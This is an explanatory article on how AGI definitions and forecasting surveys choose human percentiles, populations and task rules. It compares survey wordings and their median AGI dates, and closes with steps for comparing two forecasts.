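| Executive functions | Naming ten unrelated words, for flexible thinking | 100,000 | GPT-4, above average |
| Problem solving | Codeforces contests | About 100,000 active entrants | Gemini 3 Deep Think (2026), above the 99.8th percentile |
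| Social cognition | Persuasion by text | Online workers, canvassers and debaters | Recent models, ahead of every group tested |

Each task covers only a small part of its faculty. For example, Burnell and colleagues list persuasion under social cognition, which also includes reading facial expressions and working out what other people believe.

The AI results also come from different systems. Combining Gemini's programming, GPT-4's legal knowledge and another model's persuasiveness would describe several systems rather than one, just as combining the translator's and the bookkeeper's skills would describe two people.

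Perception, generation, attention and metacognition seem to lack even a partial distribution of human scores that could be used to rank a current system. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest for perception. It collects 258 experiments on commonsense reasoning, some on perception and many on social understanding, and reports results for 50 language models released up to April 2026. The human data are extensive, but the main measure, R², shows how closely a model's average answers follow people's, not where it would rank among them. On the text experiments, the best model reached 0.59, while two halves of the human sample agreed at 0.93.

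A score for how closely a model's answers resemble people's doesn't convert into a percentile. Many of the questions have no correct answer, such as who is to blame when several people contributed to a bad outcome. Even when a question has a correct answer, a model that avoids a common human mistake can be more accurate but score lower for resemblance. A tester could calculate percentiles from the experiments that have correct answers if each participant's results are available.

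### Which levels current systems have reached

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is at least Emerging AGI, because Morris and colleagues put much weaker systems at that level in 2023. This evidence doesn't show whether Astra also reaches Competent, Expert or Exceptional. For Competent AGI, nobody has specified the tasks or the share of them a system must pass, and most tasks have no score distribution for skilled adults.

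Even in Astra's best-documented comparison with people, whether it counts as human-level depends on the rule for combining tasks. Astra beat the median tested human on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels. If each level counts as a task, Astra passes a rule that requires beating the median on 90% of tasks but fails one that requires it on every task.

Narrow levels are easier to judge. All Codeforces entrants have some programming skill, so a rank above the 99.8th percentile supports an Exceptional rating for competitive programming, though not for software development in general.

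*AppSci-Bench* (2026), a newer benchmark published in November, tests whether models can build AI agents. Two people attempted each task, with a soft limit of four hours and help from Claude Opus 4.8, the same model used by the AI agent they were compared with. On most tasks, the agent did worse than the better of the two people. That rules out a Superhuman rating for this agent on those tasks, but two people are too few to show whether it is above or below the median.

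Public claims about AGI generally aren't based on percentiles. The blog post *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here* (2026) argues that AI has expert-level competence across many cognitive tasks and produces useful results. "Jagged" means that this competence is uneven, so the claim might satisfy a "most tasks" rule but not an "every task" one. Greg Brockman's suggestion that people might date AGI to about the launch of Astra didn't refer to a DeepMind level either.

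Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in February 2026 that AGI was five to eight years away. According to Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026), he pointed out that current systems win olympiad medals but fail at elementary mathematics, and that they cannot keep learning after release. This is close to judging AI by its weakest ability, although he also expects AGI to show "true creativity" and gave no threshold for it.

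DeepMind is still looking for such weaknesses. On 24 November 2026 it released Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 prompts that tests whether models answer simple everyday questions correctly every time. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that a new hackathon offers $50,000 for tasks that the best models still fail. If people can typically do those tasks, the models' failures would count against a claim of Competent AGI under the test for failure that Morris and colleagues propose, even without a percentile.

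## Percentile wording in forecasting surveys and questions

Anyone who asks forecasters when AI will reach human level also has to choose a population, a percentile and a rule for combining tasks. Few survey organisers have made the same choices, and the median dates they report range from 2026 to 2116. That spread reflects both disagreement about AI and differences in the questions asked.

### Two surveys that used the median

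In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans how likely machines were to soon do almost all economically relevant tasks "better than the median human (today) at each task". They told respondents to ignore tasks that law or custom reserves for people, such as jury service. The median respondent gave a 54% chance by 2028 and 70% by 2038, according to the Centre for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence*. When Zhang and Dafoe combined the answers using a method from an earlier survey of AI researchers, the combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2026.

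The phrase "median human" specifies a percentile but leaves the population unclear. In a question about translating Portuguese, it could mean the median of all people, most of whom can't do it, or the median of people who translate.

In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They asked when machines would collectively be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than "the median human paid to do that task". The combined forecast of 289 researchers gave a 50% chance of this by 2060.

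The extra words can make the threshold much higher. Both surveys used the word "median", but for a task that only 2% of adults are paid to do, a respondent in 2018 could have pictured the 50th percentile of all adults, while a respondent in 2019 could have pictured roughly the 99th.

The word "collectively" also makes the 2019 definition easier to meet, because one system could do the translation and another the bookkeeping. Some other definitions require a single system to do everything.

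### Surveys without a percentile

The largest surveys of AI researchers don't use a percentile. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 and defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked respondents to consider whether such machines were feasible, not whether anyone had adopted them. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of reaching that point by 2047.

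"Human workers" could mean typical workers or the best ones. The Centre for the Governance of AI interpreted the same wording in the 2016 survey as better than all humans at all tasks, but a respondent who pictured an average employee would also have followed the instructions.

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) specifies a human population for some narrower tasks, such as folding laundry as well and as fast as the median employee of a clothing shop, and matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students.

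The surveys asked other respondents when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, which sounds like nearly the same question. Their combined forecast in 2023 was 2116.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report from Portfolio, gives dates of 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations, based on 1,580 respondents.

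Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a smaller poll, in which the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026. The poll used two human standards. It defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Of the researchers, 22.3% thought AGI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years, so the median answer was three to five years.

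### Metaculus and the SAT

A Metaculus question on "weakly general AI" uses a percentile for one of its several tests. A single system must reach the 75th percentile of that year's students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam. In 2016 this was a score of 600 out of 800. The system has to work from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data. It must also pass for a person in conversation (a Turing test) and explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

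The question describes its tests as easy for a typical college-educated person, but three-quarters of SAT takers score below the required 600. SAT takers also aren't representative of their age group. If half of an age group took the exam and everyone else would have scored below 600, a score of 600 would be at the 87.5th percentile of the whole age group.

On 26 July 2026, Metaculus listed a median forecast of 23 August 2028 for weakly general AI, from about 1,800 forecasters. A separate question on the "first general AI system", with different tests, had a median of October 2032 from about 1,900 forecasters.

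### The Forecasting Research Institute's 90th percentile

The most exact percentile wording comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of experts and superforecasters whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly, along with members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

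1. In every primarily non-physical occupation, across all sectors, it can outperform the 90th-percentile professional employee on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The standard is how those professionals performed in 2025.
2. Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

If an occupation consists of 50 such tasks, the system has to beat the 90th-percentile professional on at least 45 of them. A system that does so on only 44 in one occupation does not meet the definition, however well it does in the others.

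The cost limit is high. If an hour of legal research by a person costs $60, the system may cost up to $300 for the same work. AGI in this sense could therefore exist for some time before it was cheap enough for employers to replace many people with it.

The "90th-percentile professional" could mean either someone who ranks at the 90th percentile of the occupation overall or whoever ranks at the 90th percentile on each task. The second standard is harder to meet because a strong all-round accountant won't be in the top tenth at every part of the job.

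A footnote on the same page instead dates AGI to the year when an AI product first outperforms the best human at nearly all non-physical work. This requires higher performance than the 90th percentile, which 10,000 people exceed in an occupation with 100,000 members. But the footnote sets no cost limit and doesn't require success in every occupation, so it isn't clear which version is harder overall.

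Forecasters probably saw the detailed definition, since the Institute presents it as the definition in the question and uses it to report the results. The footnote reads like a loose summary. But the page doesn't reproduce the full question or reconcile the two descriptions, so anyone relying on the 90th percentile should first check the question text on the LEAP website.

### What the 2050 date means

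The Institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists would agree that AGI exists. It then asked in what year this would happen, if it happened at all.

The median expert gave an 80% probability of agreement before 2100. If it happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median date was 2047.

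A reader who drops the condition will make AGI sound more imminent than the experts thought it was. Multiplying the two answers gives

0.8 × 50% = 40%

by 2050 and 0.8 × 75% = 60% by 2065. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% in the late 2050s. This is only a rough conversion, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

Forecasters must also predict how the panel will vote. Someone who expects a system to meet the definition in 2040, but thinks most panelists will dispute it until 2045, should answer 2045. The panel's membership is bound to change before 2100, and future panelists might apply the definition more or less strictly.

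Questions about votes are easy to misreport. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a forum post, examines an earlier question about what percentage of panelists in 2030 would say that AI progress had been "rapid". The survey's report presented the answers as the probability of rapid progress. A forecaster who was certain that 30 of 100 panelists would choose "rapid" would have answered 30%, even though they saw no chance of a majority choosing it.

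### The wordings side by side

| Respondents | Percentile and population | Tasks | Other conditions | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US public, 2018 | 50th, the "median human" at each task | Almost all economically relevant tasks | None on cost | 2026 |
| Machine-learning researchers, 2019 | 50th, people paid to do the task | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks | Machines count collectively | 2060 |
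| AI researchers, 2023 | None, "human workers" | Every task | Cheaper than workers; feasible | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | None, "human workers" | Every occupation | Cheaper than workers; feasible | 2116 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | None | Every task | Cheaper than people | 2042 |
| Metaculus forecasters, July 2026 | 75th, students, for one test | SAT mathematics, a Turing test, a video game | One system; limited training data | August 2028 |
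| LEAP experts, 2026 | 90th, professional employees in 2025 | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | At most five times the cost of labour; on the market; most panelists agree | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | Same | Same | Same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Researchers polled by Cybernews, October 2026 | None, a "well-trained" person | A wide range of intellectual tasks | None on cost | In three to five years |

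### Why the percentile alone can't explain the gaps

The 2019 researchers gave 2060 for the median paid worker, while the LEAP experts gave 2050 for the 90th-percentile professional. The higher percentile doesn't explain the earlier date, since a higher bar should take longer to reach. But the surveys were also more than six years apart, and the 2019 definition didn't exclude physical work.

The LEAP panel also forecast when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028, about two decades before their dates for AGI. The same panel answered both questions in the same month, so the difference in dates comes from the milestones.

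Raising the SAT requirement in the Metaculus question from the 75th to the 90th percentile may now change the forecast date very little. If two AI systems really earned perfect scores at the 2026 mathematics olympiad, the SAT is unlikely to be the hardest requirement. The Turing test, the video game or the limit on training data could still prevent a system from qualifying.

AI Impacts' definition requires machines to be cheaper than human workers, whereas LEAP's allows them to cost up to five times as much. A system that does excellent work for twice a worker's wage would meet LEAP's cost condition but not AI Impacts'.

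In the 2016 survey, researchers with a first degree from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those with one from North America expected it in 74, although both groups had the same definition.

The public and experts also disagree, though not always in the same direction. The Centre for the Governance of AI cites a study by Toby Walsh that surveyed AI experts and non-experts who were reading a news article about AI. The median expert gave an even chance by 2061, and the median non-expert gave 2039. In the 2026 LEAP survey, however, the public's date for the eight-hour software tasks was 2037, seven years later than the experts'.

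In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared earlier forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, while AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. This is a reason to check who made a forecast, although a poor record over 18 months may be weak evidence about the accuracy of forecasts for decades away.

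The answer to Metaculus's question depends on whether a system passes listed tests, the answer to LEAP's on a vote, and the answer to AI Impacts' on what would be feasible. A system in a laboratory could meet AI Impacts' definition years before it meets LEAP's, which requires the system to be on the market.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that to get a date from a survey, researchers must fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgement. For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues give a date of 2061, while Zhang and colleagues got 2058 from the same data with another method. A three-year difference between two surveys may therefore be due only to the method of analysis.

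### How much wording moves the dates

AI Impacts thought the wording of its 2016 survey had affected the answers. Earlier surveys had given median dates between 2035 and 2050, while the most comparable answer in the 2016 survey was 2057. AI Impacts found the later date less surprising because it had changed the definition, partly because it worried that people had previously "interpreted [it] to mean a relatively low level of performance". One earlier survey, by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, had asked about machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

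The later date fits that explanation but is weak evidence for it. The 2016 organisers recruited different people in a different year, and none of them were given the old definition. The new wording also changed "most professions" to "every task" and added a requirement on cost. Even if the new wording did cause the later date, we can't tell how much of the difference came from changing the required level of performance.

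The 2019 survey allows a slightly better comparison because it used two definitions at once. Zhang and colleagues gave 289 new respondents the wording "median human paid to do that task", and they gave the 2016 wording again to people from the 2016 survey. The new respondents' forecast was 2060. Among the 49 returning respondents whose answers they could match, the forecast moved from 2062 in 2016 to 2076 in 2019.

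In 2019, the returning group's forecast was 16 years later than the new group's. But its forecast had already been four years later than the 2058 date given by the 2016 respondents as a whole, so the easier wording might account for the other 12 years. This figure is very uncertain because the returning group is small and the shift in its own forecast wasn't statistically significant. The two definitions also differed in cost and in the share of tasks, not just in the percentile.

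Zhang and Dafoe doubted that wording explained why the American public expected human-level AI so much sooner than researchers did. The gap seemed too large to them, and they reported similar results from a 2017 pilot survey that they said used the researchers' definition. The first reason is plausible, but the second is wrong. The researchers' definition required machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers, while the pilot definition printed by the Centre for the Governance of AI refers to "the intelligence of an average human being". Both surveys of the public used a typical person as the standard.

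Better evidence comes from experiments in which organisers assigned questions at random. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents how likely a milestone was to be reached by certain years, and asked others in which years that likelihood would reach certain levels. In 2023, the first group put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, and the second put it 17 years away.

Asking about occupations instead of tasks has an even larger effect. In 2023, respondents who considered occupations gave a date 69 years later than those who considered tasks, and the gap was 56 years in the 2024 survey. In 2016, researchers gave a median chance of 10% that machines would manage every task within 20 years, but only 0.01% that they would manage every occupation. If occupations consist of tasks, the chance for occupations should be at least as high as the chance for tasks, since machines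 that can do every task can do every occupation.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. Before answering the occupation question, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Only the task question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Both questions compared machines with "human workers", so forecast dates can differ by decades even when the human standard is the same.

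Cybernews's poll comes closest to isolating that standard. The same researchers considered both AGI, at the level of a well-trained person, and superintelligence, well above the best human experts. While 22.3% thought AGI already existed, only 5.9% thought superintelligence did, so people evidently distinguish between very different levels of performance. But the poll's two definitions are much further apart than the 50th and 90th percentiles, and the labels "AGI" and "superintelligence" may also have affected the answers.

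No published survey seems to have randomised either the percentile or the population, so any figure for how many years a higher percentile adds to a forecast is a guess. In a simple experiment, organisers could give a random half of respondents the LEAP definition with "the median professional" and the other half the same definition with "the 90th-percentile professional". The same design could compare the median professional with the median adult.

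### Comparing two forecasts with different percentiles

Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. Readers therefore can't compare its date with LEAP's or grade the prediction fairly when the year is over.

The following steps work for most pairs where both definitions exist. The example compares AI Impacts' 2042 date for every task with the LEAP experts' 2050 date.

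1. Find the full text of both questions. For each, write down the population, percentile, tasks, aggregation rule and reference year, then any conditions on cost, availability and resolution. Headlines and summaries often leave some of these out.

2. Convert both percentiles to one population if possible. For an occupation that 2% of adults practise, LEAP's standard is the 99.8th percentile of all adults, assuming that everyone outside the occupation is worse at the work. AI Impacts gives no percentile, so try both readings of "human workers". The typical worker is at the 99th percentile of all adults, and the best worker is above everyone else.

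3. Check whether meeting one definition would mean meeting the other. If it would, a consistent forecaster can't give the harder definition an earlier date. Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than the best workers have all the abilities that LEAP requires. If "human workers" means typical ones, they might still fall short of LEAP's 90th percentile, and neither definition includes the other.

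4. Put the dates on the same footing. Look for conditions such as "if before 2100", and check whether both dates refer to a 50% chance. LEAP's 2050 becomes the late 2050s without its condition. AI Impacts' usual method fits curves that eventually reach 100%, so its date is closer in kind to the conditional 2050. Note when each survey took place, too. The AI Impacts respondents answered about 16 months before the LEAP panel.

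5. Compare the respondents. AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading AI venues, whereas LEAP's experts also include economists and policy researchers. The best check is a question that both groups answered, or a group that answered both questions.

6. Attribute to the percentile only what is left. AI takes months to pass from the median to the top of the human range on some tasks and decades on others, so give a range of years rather than one correction. If "human workers" means the best ones, LEAP's percentile is the lower of the two and can't explain why its date is eight years later. If it means typical workers, the percentile may explain some of the gap, but so may the vote, the requirement that the system be on sale, or the choice of experts.
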